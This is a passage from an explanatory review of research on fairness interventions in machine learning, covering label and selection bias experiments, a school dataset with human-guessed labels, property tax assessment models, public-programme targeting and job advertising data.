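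Distorted test data can also make an intervention look better than it is. In one example, Akpinar and colleagues removed members of one group from the data and then applied the correlation remover. The intervention seemed to improve accuracy by larger amounts as the bias grew when they tested it on the distorted data, but it did not improve accuracy significantly on the undistorted data.

### When relabelling helps and when it harms

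Legast and colleagues summarised how each procedure performed on undistorted data, excluding the highest intensities of bias. In the table below, "near full repair" means results close to those of a model trained on undistorted data, and "no benefit" means effects that were neutral or mostly negative.

| Procedure | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Some benefit | Near full repair | Near full repair |
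| Massaging | Some benefit | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Unawareness | Some benefit | Near full repair | Near full repair |
| Equalized odds adjustment | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| Calibrated equalized odds | No benefit | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Near full repair | Adds unfairness | Adds unfairness |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Adds unfairness |
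| Reject option, average odds | Mixed | Mixed | No benefit |

These ratings combine accuracy with several measures of fairness, so "some benefit" does not mean that accuracy rose. Under label bias, for instance, massaging narrowed the gaps between groups in almost every case, but its accuracy was moderate at best and sometimes slightly below the unmitigated model's.

In the sample of 75 men and 75 women, reweighing gives men who passed a weight of 1.5 and men who failed a weight of 0.75, and swaps these weights for women. This exactly restores the original proportions, which is why the method suits selection bias. In the experiments, reweighing either raised accuracy or kept it close to the unmitigated model's under both kinds of selection bias. Under label bias, its effect on accuracy depended on the dataset, and accuracy fell when the bias was intense.

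Massaging, by contrast, would have to change about 12 men's labels from fail to pass and about 12 women's from pass to fail to equalise the pass rates of the same 150 students. All the original labels were right, so the method would create the label bias it is meant to remove. On the science and technology course, this unfairness towards women grew steadily with the intensity of malicious selection.

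Self-selection makes massaging even less suitable. If 40 of the 50 men who failed drop out of the data, 50 of the remaining 60 men pass, or 83%, compared with 50% of women. Massaging can only raise men's labels and lower women's, so it cannot reduce this gap and may widen it.

Under label bias, the same operation makes sense. Lowering men's marks does not change who is in the data, so the gap in recorded pass rates correctly reflects how many passes are missing. The men who narrowly failed are also the most likely to have deserved a pass. Reject option classification aimed at demographic parity relies on the same logic and worked best at moderate and high levels of label bias. At low levels, it reduced accuracy on the balanced school data.

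All three groups of researchers found such losses at low levels of bias. Wick and colleagues' fair models did worse at first on the unequal COMPAS data, and Akpinar and colleagues' constraint did worse than ordinary training when few cases were missing. An intervention introduces some errors of its own, and if the labels are nearly right, it has few existing errors to correct.

### Missing people and wrong labels

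Selection bias often did little damage to begin with. Removing male students at random had a negligible effect on the models for the online courses. Self-selection and moderate malicious selection also had little effect there when the models could use all 17 features, including how often students logged in. When Legast and colleagues kept only nine basic features, such as age and region, the models relied more on gender, and selection bias made them less fair. Label bias greatly reduced both accuracy and fairness, although overall accuracy hardly changed where men were a small minority.

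*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference on other datasets. The researchers changed the labels of some members of the disadvantaged group from positive to negative, with a flip factor of 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and separately varied how many members of the group the training data contained. Label bias increased unfairness much more than under-representation did. Label bias consistently changed the disadvantaged group's true positive rate, but its effect on the other group differed between datasets. Even a flip factor of 0.2 could change fairness considerably.

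They also tested proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group, just as a neighbourhood may reveal race. Under-representation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while label bias combined with proxies could be far more harmful. A model can learn a bias against one group only if something in the data distinguishes that group, and withholding gender or race doesn't help much if other features reveal it. Legast and colleagues expect that withholding gender would have worked less well if the students' other features had been more closely related to it.

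Ceccon and colleagues measured unfairness, so their results do not show whether an intervention would raise accuracy. They do suggest that a gain is more likely when labels are biased than when one group has too few cases, because label bias creates many errors that an intervention could correct, while a shortage of cases may create few.

That conclusion depends on how similar the groups are, because data about one group cannot make up for missing data about the other if the two differ. In the online courses, a model trained only on women also made good predictions for men. When self-selection had distorted the data and the features were weak, a model trained without any men was overall at least as accurate and fair as one trained on the undistorted data. Akpinar and colleagues gave their two groups different rules. When they removed 99% of group B at random, about 60 of its members remained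 in the training data, and the constrained model's agreement with the best rule in that group fell to 69%.

### Does the design assume its answer?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the researchers choose a fair world in which the intervention's goal is already true. If men and women really pass at the same rate, a perfect model satisfies demographic parity, so its accuracy and fairness cannot conflict. One NeurIPS reviewer thought most researchers in the field already understood this and worried that Wick and colleagues were attacking a straw man. The reviewer later accepted that there might be more confusion about label bias than they had thought.

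The choice of datasets strengthens the objection. Legast and colleagues picked courses with small gaps in pass rates and created a dataset with no gap by removing girls who had passed. They excluded the original school data from their comparison of procedures because its gap of 5.7 points violated the assumption that the groups are alike. Many lending and criminal justice datasets have much larger gaps, and nobody knows how much of each gap is due to bias.

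Wick and colleagues anticipated the charge and reply that a fair model is not necessarily accurate, since a model that guesses at random also satisfies demographic parity. Their assumption allows fairness to improve accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. They add that where the assumption is false, their conclusions do not apply and enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy. Legast and colleagues reply that their original data need not be free of bias. The data only have to represent one possible fair world, so that researchers can test whether a procedure leads back to it. They leave others to decide what counts as fair.

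These replies are convincing, but they show only that the experiments provide information about which procedures can undo which kinds of bias. Twelve of the 24 combinations in the table above brought no benefit or added unfairness, even though the researchers had chosen conditions that suited the interventions.

The replies do not support a broader claim. Legast and colleagues write that they "empirically confirm" the absence of a fairness-accuracy trade-off, but they assume that an intervention should move predictions towards the fairer labels. A bank that makes this assumption needs evidence that its own records are biased, which the experiments cannot provide. The most informative tests for such a bank are those where the fairness goal did not hold in the unbiased data. On the COMPAS data with unequal reoffending rates, parity improved performance only when label bias was large. Akpinar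 and colleagues' constraint could not find the best rule at all when base rates were unequal.

The artificial biases are also simpler than real ones. Legast and colleagues applied one distortion at a time, but a bank's records may have both wrong labels and missing applicants. In Blum and Stangl's theory, reweighing can fail when these two problems are combined. Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating their simulations as proof that an intervention works in practice, and recommend using their tool mainly with generated data.

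A bank would also have to know which kind of bias its data contains before choosing a procedure. Reject option classification aimed at demographic parity was the best choice for label bias and one of the worst for selection bias. Legast and colleagues searched the scores on distorted data for patterns that could be used to predict how a procedure performs on fair data, but found none reliable enough to replace a test on undistorted data.

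## Real data with both biased and fairer labels

A test on fairer labels is rarely possible, because most organisations have only the labels in their records. Research on fairness interventions has had this problem from the start. In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) changed how a decision tree splits cases and labels its final branches so that it would discriminate less. They did so because past discrimination often biases the available data, yet they reported that discrimination fell with "only little loss in accuracy". Legast and colleagues, however, date the first observations of fairness and accuracy rising together to the same year.

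Kamiran and Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques*, also measured accuracy against recorded labels. On Adult, one intervention cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Accuracy also fell very little on the 2001 Dutch census, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation. If employers had treated women unfairly, some of the predictions newly counted as errors may have corrected for that, but we can't tell how many from the recorded labels.

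Researchers can create a second set of labels by artificially distorting a dataset, but the formulas they use usually treat everyone in a group alike. Real prejudice also depends on the habits, background and other characteristics of the person being judged. Researchers may design the distortion around the same assumptions as their intervention, which would make the intervention look better than it is.

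### Guessing who would pass

Lenders and Calders, in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, therefore asked people to supply the biased labels. They started with records of pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools from 2005 and 2006. The fairer label is whether a pupil passed the final exam of a maths or Portuguese course by scoring at least 10 out of 20. They treated these results as fair because every pupil could sit the exam, whereas an applicant refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it. The pass rates were also similar, at 84.3% for girls and 80.8% for boys.

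*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes a pilot study that tested the expectation that people would underestimate boys because of stereotypes that they are lazy or immature at school. Volunteers guessed the marks of the same eight pupils, but some saw the profiles with the sexes swapped. They guessed lower marks for some profiles when these carried a boy's name. For one profile, the boy's version received 0.6 marks more than the girl's from volunteers who had no prompting, but 3.0 marks fewer from volunteers who had first seen a chart suggesting that boys do worse.

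In the main study, 107 volunteers each ranked eight pupils, four boys and four girls, and guessed each one's mark, which produced 856 records. Lenders and Calders recruited the volunteers through social media and websites where people fill in each other's surveys. Each pupil's profile gave a first name and eight facts, such as study time, absences, alcohol consumption and parents' education.

Some volunteers saw no other information. Others first saw three example pupils, two boys with marks of 5 and 10 and a girl with 17. A third group saw a chart in which risk factors such as frequent absence harmed boys' chances of passing more than girls'.

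### Whom the volunteers misjudged

Lenders and Calders converted the guesses into passes and fails in two ways. The simpler conversion counts a guessed mark of 10 or more as a pass. The other also uses the rankings, so that each volunteer's two lowest-ranked pupils fail and the two highest-ranked pass. They used the ranking conversion in their experiments, because the simpler one labels many failing pupils as passes and most interventions target the opposite error. It gives these labels:

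| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Guessed to pass | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Guessed to fail, among those who passed | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Guessed to pass, among those who failed | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

The guesses widen the gap in pass rates from 3.5 points to 17.8 points. They match the actual result for 673 of the 856 records, or 78.6%.

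The volunteers' mistakes also followed stereotypes about good and bad pupils. Of the 159 pupils they wrongly expected to fail, 94 had reported less than two hours of study. Among all pupils who studied that little, the volunteers wrongly expected 36% of the boys and 32% of the girls to fail. Among the heaviest drinkers, they misjudged 34% of the boys and 37% of the girls.

More boys than girls studied little or drank heavily, so these stereotypes affected more boys. The stereotypes don't explain the whole difference, because among pupils who studied for longer, the volunteers still wrongly failed 16% of boys and 8% of girls. A fairness constraint that compares boys with girls may do little for a girl whom people misjudge because she drinks. Legast and colleagues subtracted the same number of marks from every boy in their label-bias experiment, which would not reproduce this pattern.

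### Four interventions scored on both sets of labels

*Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) introduced the full dataset and reported that some interventions do well in the usual tests but less well on the fairer labels. Lenders explains that four interventions learned from the guesses and were scored on both the guesses and the actual results, using ten-fold cross-validation. For comparison, Lenders and Calders trained one model on the guesses without any intervention and another on the actual results.

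Two of the interventions, massaging and situation testing, correct the training labels. Situation testing compares each pupil with similar boys and similar girls, and treats a large difference between the two groups as a sign of discrimination. The other two, exponentiated gradient and meta fair learning, train a model under a demographic parity constraint.

On the actual results, massaging and exponentiated gradient narrowed the gap between boys and girls but lowered accuracy. Lenders calls this "window dressing" because more boys passed, but not necessarily those who deserved to. Situation testing looked more promising, especially with logistic regression. Meta fair learning had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap. The plotted accuracies are roughly between 70% and 80%, so the differences are a few points.

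Massaging and exponentiated gradient appeared to offer a good balance between fairness and accuracy when evaluated against the guessed labels, so a researcher with only those labels would have recommended them.

Lenders's account is inconsistent about accuracy, however. It describes the model with no intervention as the worst on both accuracy and fairness when scored on the actual results, but also describes massaging and exponentiated gradient as less accurate than no intervention. The results varied by type of model, which may explain the conflict, but the inconsistency makes the reported loss of accuracy less certain.

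### Why closing the same gap can help or harm

The counts in the table suggest why interventions with equally good fairness scores can differ so much. Suppose a model reproduces the guesses exactly, and an intervention then equalises the pass rates by changing 76 decisions. It could pass 76 more boys, fail 76 more girls, or do half of each. If it picks the pupils at random, the expected results are:

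| Change | Accuracy on the guesses | Accuracy on the actual results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78.6% |
| Pass 76 more boys | 91.1% | 80.1% |
| Pass 38 more boys and fail 38 more girls | 91.1% | 75.4% |
| Fail 76 more girls | 91.1% | 70.7% |

All three changes close the gap completely and lower accuracy on the volunteers' guesses by 8.9 points. On the actual results, passing more boys raises accuracy by 1.5 points, because 58% of the boys whom the volunteers failed had in fact passed. Failing more girls lowers it by 7.9 points, because 95% of the girls whom the volunteers passed really did pass.

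Massaging makes about as many changes in each direction, so it would push girls' pass rate further below the true rate of 84%. The changes are made to borderline pupils instead of random ones, which should reduce the damage. An intervention that only passed more boys, and picked only deserving ones, would gain the full 8.9 points, but the guesses aren't a reliable way to identify those boys.

### Ten methods on the same pupils

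Defrance and colleagues used the same data in ABCFair, the benchmark that also covers the census tasks. They trained a small neural network on the guesses, both without a fairness method and with each of ten. Four of the methods change the training data, five change the training procedure, and one sets group thresholds. The five that change the training procedure include unfairness penalties and a constraint, so this experiment directly tests whether those can improve accuracy.

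The researchers tried five strengths of each method and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They chose the network's settings using the version without a fairness method, so careless tuning of that version is unlikely to explain their findings.

Accuracy fell as fairness rose when the models were scored on the guesses, but it rose with fairness when the same models were scored on the actual results. Methods that did better on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

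A reversal of this kind is partly a matter of arithmetic. With the ranking conversion, the guess and the actual result differ for 183 pupils, and any decision about one of them is right on one set of labels and wrong on the other. If c is the number of correct decisions among the remaining 673 pupils, then across the whole dataset

accuracy on the guesses + accuracy on the actual results = (2c + 183) / 856

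So two models with the same c must rank in opposite orders on the two sets of labels, unless they tie. The reversal that Defrance and colleagues found suggests their methods differed mainly in how they treated pupils the volunteers had misjudged.

Defrance and colleagues' result is more favourable to fairness methods than Lenders's, even though both experiments included exponentiated gradient. The experiments used different models and settings, and Defrance's considered parents' education as well as sex. A method may also close the gap by passing more boys under some settings and failing more girls under others.

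### A rule that passes everyone

Part of the accuracy gain on the actual results may have little to do with fairness. The volunteers underestimated how many pupils passed, so any intervention that raises the predicted pass rate is likely to improve accuracy. Because 707 of the 856 pupils passed, a rule that passes everyone is 82.6% accurate and satisfies demographic parity perfectly, which beats the volunteers' guesses on both measures.

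Passing 76 more boys at random raises accuracy from 78.6% to 80.1%, but lowers balanced accuracy from 80.7% to 73.2%, because many of the extra boys really did fail. To show that a fairness method identifies misjudged pupils, researchers would have to compare it with passing the same number of extra pupils at random.

### Modelling the bias instead of constraining the outcome

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) used these data to test a method without a fairness constraint. A researcher specifies how the bias probably arose, and training uses the label-bias formula from the first section to account for it. The formula converts the network's estimate of a pupil's true chance of passing into the chance that a volunteer would guess a pass, which is then compared with the recorded guess. Volunteers guessed that about 30% of the boys who passed would fail, and that about 9%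 of the boys who failed would pass. A boy with an 80% chance of passing therefore has only about a 58% chance of being guessed to pass. Because training accounts for this difference, the network can learn the 80% even though only about 58% of the labels for such boys are passes.

Adriaensen and colleagues report a higher F1 on the actual results than the methods they compared it with, some of which did better when scored against the guesses. But they estimated the bias from data that included both sets of labels. Even a small sample of actual results provides information that ordinary fairness methods don't use, so the comparison is uneven. The higher F1 is also evidence for modelling the bias correctly, not for imposing equality between groups.

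### How far the school results carry

The dataset is small, with 856 records, only 149 of them failures. If two models' pass/fail predictions disagree on 10% of the records, chance alone gives the difference in their accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Some pupils appear twice, once for maths and once for Portuguese, so the records are not fully independent. Lenders and Calders also left out everyone with a final mark of zero, so the data lack some of the clearest failures.

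The researchers created part of the bias by showing some volunteers stereotypes about boys before asking for guesses, and the pilot suggests that this can matter more than the prejudice people already have. Their ranking conversion also labels at least a quarter of the pupils as failing, although only 17% did fail. The simpler conversion labelled 170 pupils as failing, close to the true number, while the ranking conversion labelled 284. Volunteers with nothing at stake may also judge differently from teachers or loan officers, who have more information and answer for their decisions.

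Defrance and colleagues assume the actual results are far less biased than the guesses, but think some bias probably remains. Lenders points out that some families can pay for tutors, so the results show who passed but not who had a fair chance to prepare. An intervention that made up for unequal preparation would lose accuracy on these labels too.

The data also suit demographic parity unusually well. Under parity, a perfect predictor would lose only 1.8 points on the actual results, compared with 8.9 on the guesses. If girls had passed far more often than boys, the loss on the actual results would have been larger. The experiments therefore show that real human prejudice can make a gain in accuracy look like a loss, in a case where the groups' true outcomes were nearly equal.

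Nobody has yet repeated the test on a range of other data, because few datasets have both biased and fairer labels. Legast and colleagues reviewed nine earlier comparisons of fairness methods and found only two that used such a dataset. One was ABCFair, and the other generated its data artificially. In March 2026 they were still calling for more datasets of this kind.

Banks already have some of the data such a dataset needs, because they know which borrowers repaid. For refused applicants, whose outcomes are missing, Lenders suggests estimating them with a model trained on the known outcomes. A researcher could test this idea on the school data by hiding the exam results of pupils the volunteers marked as failing, then comparing the model's estimates with those results.

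## Studies of public services, property taxes and job advertising

Few organisations have a second, fairer set of labels, but most can train a model on older records and check its predictions against later outcomes. Researchers have done this with property assessments, social programmes and job advertisements. In the studies where accuracy clearly rose along with fairness, the gain came from better data or a different model structure, without a fairness constraint.

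### Why cheap homes carry too much property tax

US counties tax a home in proportion to its assessed value, an estimate of its sale price. Buyers can see inside a home, but assessors often know only a few facts, such as its size and age, so their estimates fall too close to the local average. Cheap homes are assessed too high and expensive homes too low. This makes the tax regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value.

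If an assessor knows only the average price of two homes worth $200,000 and $400,000, both get an assessment of $300,000. At a 1% tax rate, each owner's bill is $3,000.

| | $200,000 home | $400,000 home | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor knows only the average | Assessed at $300,000, pays 1.5% | Assessed at $300,000, pays 0.75% | 37.5% |
| Assessor knows more | Assessed at $250,000, pays 1.25% | Assessed at $350,000, pays 0.875% | 18.75% |

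Better information moves both estimates towards the true values, which reduces both error and unfairness. The two would not shrink together if only the owners of expensive homes received corrections. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023. A successful appeal usually lowers an assessment, so appeals can make assessments both more accurate and more regressive.

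*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* tests which pattern is more common, using 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. The researchers treat a home's sale price S as its true value and compare it with the assessed value A. Their main accuracy measure is the average of |A − S|/S, which equals the average percentage error in the tax bill if there are no exemptions. One of their three fairness measures is the slope of a line fitted to log(A/S) against log S. A negative slope means assessments are regressive, with cheaper homes assessed higher relative to their price. By this measure, 98% of counties had regressive assessments.

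The researchers also derive a formula that links this slope to the model's squared error in log prices. More accurate assessments are not always fairer under the formula, because the result also depends on how widely the assessments vary. But suppose a model gives each home the average log price of all homes with the same features, which is the best prediction under squared error. The formula then reduces to

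slope = R² − 1

where R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the model explains. A model that explains 80% of the variation has a slope of −0.2, and one that explains 90% has a slope of −0.1. For models of this kind, accuracy and fairness are the same quantity, so it is unsurprising that they usually improve together.

The slope also exaggerates unfairness somewhat, because a home looks over-assessed if its seller accepts a low offer, even when the assessment was right. This exaggeration matters less when the researchers compare two models on the same sales.

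### What more information did

In the first experiment, the researchers trained two linear models for each of 2,059 counties and tested them on the most recent year of sales. One model used three property characteristics, and the other added one to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a random forest for 1,619 counties on the county's existing assessment and the date of sale, then added Census data about the neighbourhood, such as education, income and unemployment. They left out data on race. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other nine one improved and the other worsened.

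The models had no fairness constraint or penalty, and all of the gain in accuracy came from extra information. The success rates of 99.9% and 96% also leave out counties where at least one of the two changes was too small to detect. These were more than half of the counties in the first experiment and 85% in the second. The researchers add that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use strong models.

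Changing a model's structure can have a similar effect. Candogan, Han and Lu (2023), in *Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation*, started from the model that Cook County used in 2022. They sorted homes into segments by the previous year's assessment, trained the model separately on each segment, and blended the results near the boundaries so that similar homes would not get very different values. The new assessments were less regressive and had a higher R² than the original model's, again without a constraint. Sorting by the previous assessment may also have given the model new information.

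### A penalty on regressivity

Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, tested an unfairness penalty directly. They worked with the Cook County assessor's office and used 382,897 sales from 2016 to 2024, plus 26,641 sales from 2025 as a later test. They kept the data, the features and the type of model fixed, and changed only what the model minimises. If eᵢ is the error in the log price of home i, their first method is to

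minimise the average of eᵢ² + λ · Cov(e, log price)²

The covariance is zero when errors show no overall trend from cheap homes to expensive ones. A second method approximates this penalty by giving more weight to errors on the cheapest and most expensive homes. The table shows one version of the second method, whose strength the researchers chose by cross-validation.

| | Held-out sales, no penalty | Held-out sales, penalty | 2025 sales, no penalty | 2025 sales, penalty |
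|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-related bias | −0.088 | −0.045 | −0.103 | −0.062 |
| R² for prices in dollars | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| Change in log-price error | | +3.1% | | +1.7% |

A price-related bias of −0.088 means that the ratio of assessed value to price falls by about 8.8% each time a home's value doubles. The penalty roughly halved this bias on the held-out sales and cut it by 39% on the 2025 sales.

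The effect on accuracy depends on the measure. R² in dollars rose very slightly, which Acevedo Villena and colleagues attribute to a shift in the overall level of the valuations. The error in log prices, which the model was trained to minimise, got slightly worse. It also got worse in eight other counties, and both methods reduced regressivity in all eight. Overall, fairness improved a lot and accuracy fell a little.

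A penalty reduces accuracy because, without new information, the best predictions are regressive and the penalty has to move the model away from them. The formula for the slope shows why the loss is small. The simplest way to reduce the slope is to stretch the predictions, lowering the low ones and raising the high ones. For a model that explains 90% of the variation in log prices, increasing each prediction's distance from the average by 5.6% halves the slope and raises the typical error by only 1.4%. Removing the slope entirely takes a stretch of 11% and raises the error by 5.4%, so the second half of the correction adds about three times as much error as the first. Acevedo Villena and colleagues found that simply rescaling the ordinary model's predictions gave a similar trade-off to their first method at moderate strengths.

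Cook County has added the first method as an option in its public software. The published results come from the researchers' version of the county's model and do not measure effects on actual tax bills.

### Choosing whom to help

An assessor has to value every home, but many public programmes can help only a fixed number of people. The best-known evidence on such programmes is from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, which the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They studied four problems:

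| Setting | What the model predicts | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within 12 months | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for pupils, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 pupils | Pupils old for their grade, and others |
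| Classroom fundraising, DonorsChoose website | Project not fully funded within four months | 1,000 projects | Poorer schools, and others |

The first three came from work with government agencies. The researchers invented the support programme in the fourth so that others could repeat the analysis on public data.

They measured performance by precision among the people selected, meaning the share of the k selected people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. For fairness they compared recall, the share of each group's true cases that the programme reaches, so equal recall is the same as equal opportunity. With N people, P true cases and T true cases among the k selected,

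precision = T / k

accuracy = (N − P − k + 2T) / N

When k is fixed, precision and accuracy therefore rise and fall together, but precision changes far more. With 10,000 people and 500 places, reaching five more true cases raises precision by one percentage point and accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

The unadjusted models had large gaps in recall. In the mental health setting, recall was about 50% higher for white people, and the gap between groups of pupils in El Salvador reached 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues closed these gaps by setting a separate threshold for each group while keeping the total number of places the same. They used one period's data to choose the number of places for each group and tested the result on a later period, repeating this for five to ten periods in each setting.

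Precision hardly changed. In the main comparison, it differed by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In one test period of the mental health setting, it fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models tested.

A hypothetical programme with 500 places shows how this can happen. Using its model, the programme gives 300 places to group A and reaches 150 of that group's 375 true cases, a recall of 40%. It gives the other 200 places to group B and reaches 100 of 400 true cases, a recall of 25%. Overall precision is 50%. The programme then moves 58 places from A to B. If half of the people near the cut-off in each group are true cases, it loses 29 true cases in A and gains 29 in B. Recall becomes about 32% in each group, and precision stays at 50%. If only 45% of the newly selected people in B were true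 cases, the programme would lose about three true cases in total, and precision would fall by 0.6 percentage points.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that having few places helps to limit the loss of accuracy. When a programme selects only people at very high risk, many similar people fall just below the cut-off, so the programme can swap some of them in with little loss. They expect larger losses where programmes have more places or where a model predicts much less accurately for one group.

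Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study quoted Ghani as saying, "You actually can get both." That is true if he meant that a programme can be fairer and keep nearly all of its accuracy, but the study found no gain in accuracy. If a model ranks people correctly, the unadjusted list already contains the k people at highest risk, so replacing any of them cannot raise the expected precision. The lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that the loss was zero. In El Salvador, a loss of one percentage point would mean reaching 100 fewer pupils who were going to drop out.

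Related work by the same researchers points to small losses. *Case Study* (Rodolfa 2020) describes a Los Angeles programme that offered social services to people likely to face another criminal case. Rodolfa and colleagues later described the result as a very modest decrease in accuracy. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Ghani (2022) showed a "policy menu" in which the most efficient design was 72.7% efficient and two fairer designs each had an additional cost of 2%.

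### Other methods on the same four problems

The same researchers compared group thresholds with other interventions in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021). One was a constraint that Zafar and colleagues designed to equalise false negative rates during training. It narrowed the gap in recall only slightly in three settings and made it much wider in El Salvador.

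Lamba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the method and the task. The constraint equalises rates at the model's ordinary cut-off, but the programme selects only the people with the highest scores. Suppose recall is equal when 1,000 people from each group are above the ordinary cut-off. If group A's scores are mostly higher, nearly all of the top 500 could still come from group A. The result is therefore weak evidence about constraints in general, but a useful warning for any programme with limited places.

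Other interventions were unreliable. Withholding the protected attribute made the mental health models slightly less fair and had no effect on the housing models. Changing the mix of groups and outcomes in the training data helped in two settings but never produced a fair model in the other two.

Lamba and colleagues also trained many ordinary models and picked one for both fairness and precision. This closed the gap in the fundraising setting but lost nearly half of the model's precision, and it did not narrow the gap in the housing setting. Choosing among equally accurate models, which had looked promising in the tuning studies, works only if the search happens to produce a model that is both fair and accurate.

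Group thresholds, the strongest general method in those tuning studies, were also the most reliable here. They removed the gap in most cases with a negligible loss of precision. The researchers then tried choosing or training a separate model for each group, which might have raised precision by fitting each group better. Precision was about the same or slightly lower in three settings. In El Salvador it may have been slightly higher, but the difference was far from significant. Training separate models on the small housing dataset lowered precision considerably. Combining thresholds with the other interventions did not raise precision either.

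### Who sees the advertisement for a senior job

Advertising companies predict which users will click on an advertisement and use the predictions to decide what to show. If a model learns that men click more often on advertisements for senior jobs, women may see fewer of them. *Fair Job* (Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone, 2024) released data from five months of a job campaign by the advertising company Criteo. The dataset, called FairJob, has 1,072,226 rows, each recording one job advertisement shown to one user. Users clicked on 0.7% of the advertisements, so a model that never predicts a click is 99.3% accurate.

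Criteo does not know users' gender, so the dataset instead records whether a user mostly looks at products aimed at women or at men. The researchers trained logistic regressions with an unfairness penalty at strengths from 0.1 to 5. As the penalty grew, the gap in predicted clicks on senior jobs narrowed, but accuracy fell as measured by log-loss, which reflects how far the predicted probabilities are from what users did.

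Two other "utility" measures, which are higher when a model gives high scores to the advertisements that users clicked, rose slightly at penalty strengths of 0.5 and 1. Women were 39% of the campaign's users but 54% of the population that Criteo's advertising reaches. The second measure corrects for this difference by counting a woman's click about 1.8 times as much as a man's, which could favour a model that raises women's scores.

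The utility measures also barely distinguish a good model from a useless one. In a separate test, a model that had learned nothing from the features scored 0.01009 on the first measure, while two versions of XGBoost scored 0.01017 and 0.01037. On the second measure, the useless model scored better than the version of XGBoost that used the gender substitute. A slight rise on either measure is therefore poor evidence that the penalty improved the predictions.

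These data should also allow demographic parity with little loss of accuracy, because the base rates for the two gender groups are similar. Among users who saw advertisements for senior jobs, 0.76% of those classed as women clicked, compared with 0.72% of those classed as men. Vladimirova and colleagues note that the loss from imposing parity is often small.

### People whose outcomes stay unknown

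Field studies include goals and limits that benchmarks often leave out, such as a fixed number of places. Testing on later periods is more realistic than splitting one dataset at random, because policies and populations change. A group threshold that worked last year may not work next year, which only a test on later data can show.

Their main weakness is that organisations often see outcomes only for some people. Criteo can observe whether a user clicks on an advertisement only if it shows it to them. It was also nearly twice as likely to include men as women in the job campaign. If 131 men and 73 women enter a campaign and the model shows a senior job to half of each group, it satisfies demographic parity within the campaign, but about 66 men and 37 women see the job.

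San Jose has a similar problem because it learns about most violations through inspections, and it cannot inspect every building every year. If inspectors have rarely visited a neighbourhood, the records may make it look safer than it is.

Assessors see prices only for homes that sell. In 2023, the national property data contained about 3 million sold homes and 101 million assessed ones. The two groups looked similar in size, age and number of bedrooms. The researchers repeated their Census experiment in ten counties, giving more weight to homes in areas where few homes sell. Nearly all of the changes kept the same direction, but some became much smaller. In Rankin County, Mississippi, average error fell by 0.6 percentage points with the weighting, compared with 4.8 without it. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the data do not record, such as the condition of the kitchen.

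The recorded outcomes may be biased as well. Controlled experiments showed that label bias can make a gain look like a loss, but nobody knows how much of it there is in field data. Lamba and colleagues warn that arrests are a poor measure of crime, and jail bookings have some of the same problem. This matters less if the programme aims to keep people out of jail, because a booking is then the right outcome to predict even when the police acted unfairly. But bookings could be misleading if the programme aims to find the people who most need mental health care.

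Sale prices have a similar flaw, because they may reflect discrimination. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* cites research that found homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods undervalued by as much as 23% compared with similar homes elsewhere. The study counts an assessment as accurate if it matches such a price. The researchers argue that matching it would still make taxes fairer, because owners in these neighbourhoods already pay too much tax relative to their homes' sale value.

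Past records also cannot show what happens once people act on a model's advice. If outreach keeps someone out of jail, a correct prediction will look like a mistake in the next year's data. Case workers may ignore some recommendations, and the help may work better for one group than another. To measure these effects, an agency would have to run the constrained and unconstrained models side by side, and none of these studies included such a trial.
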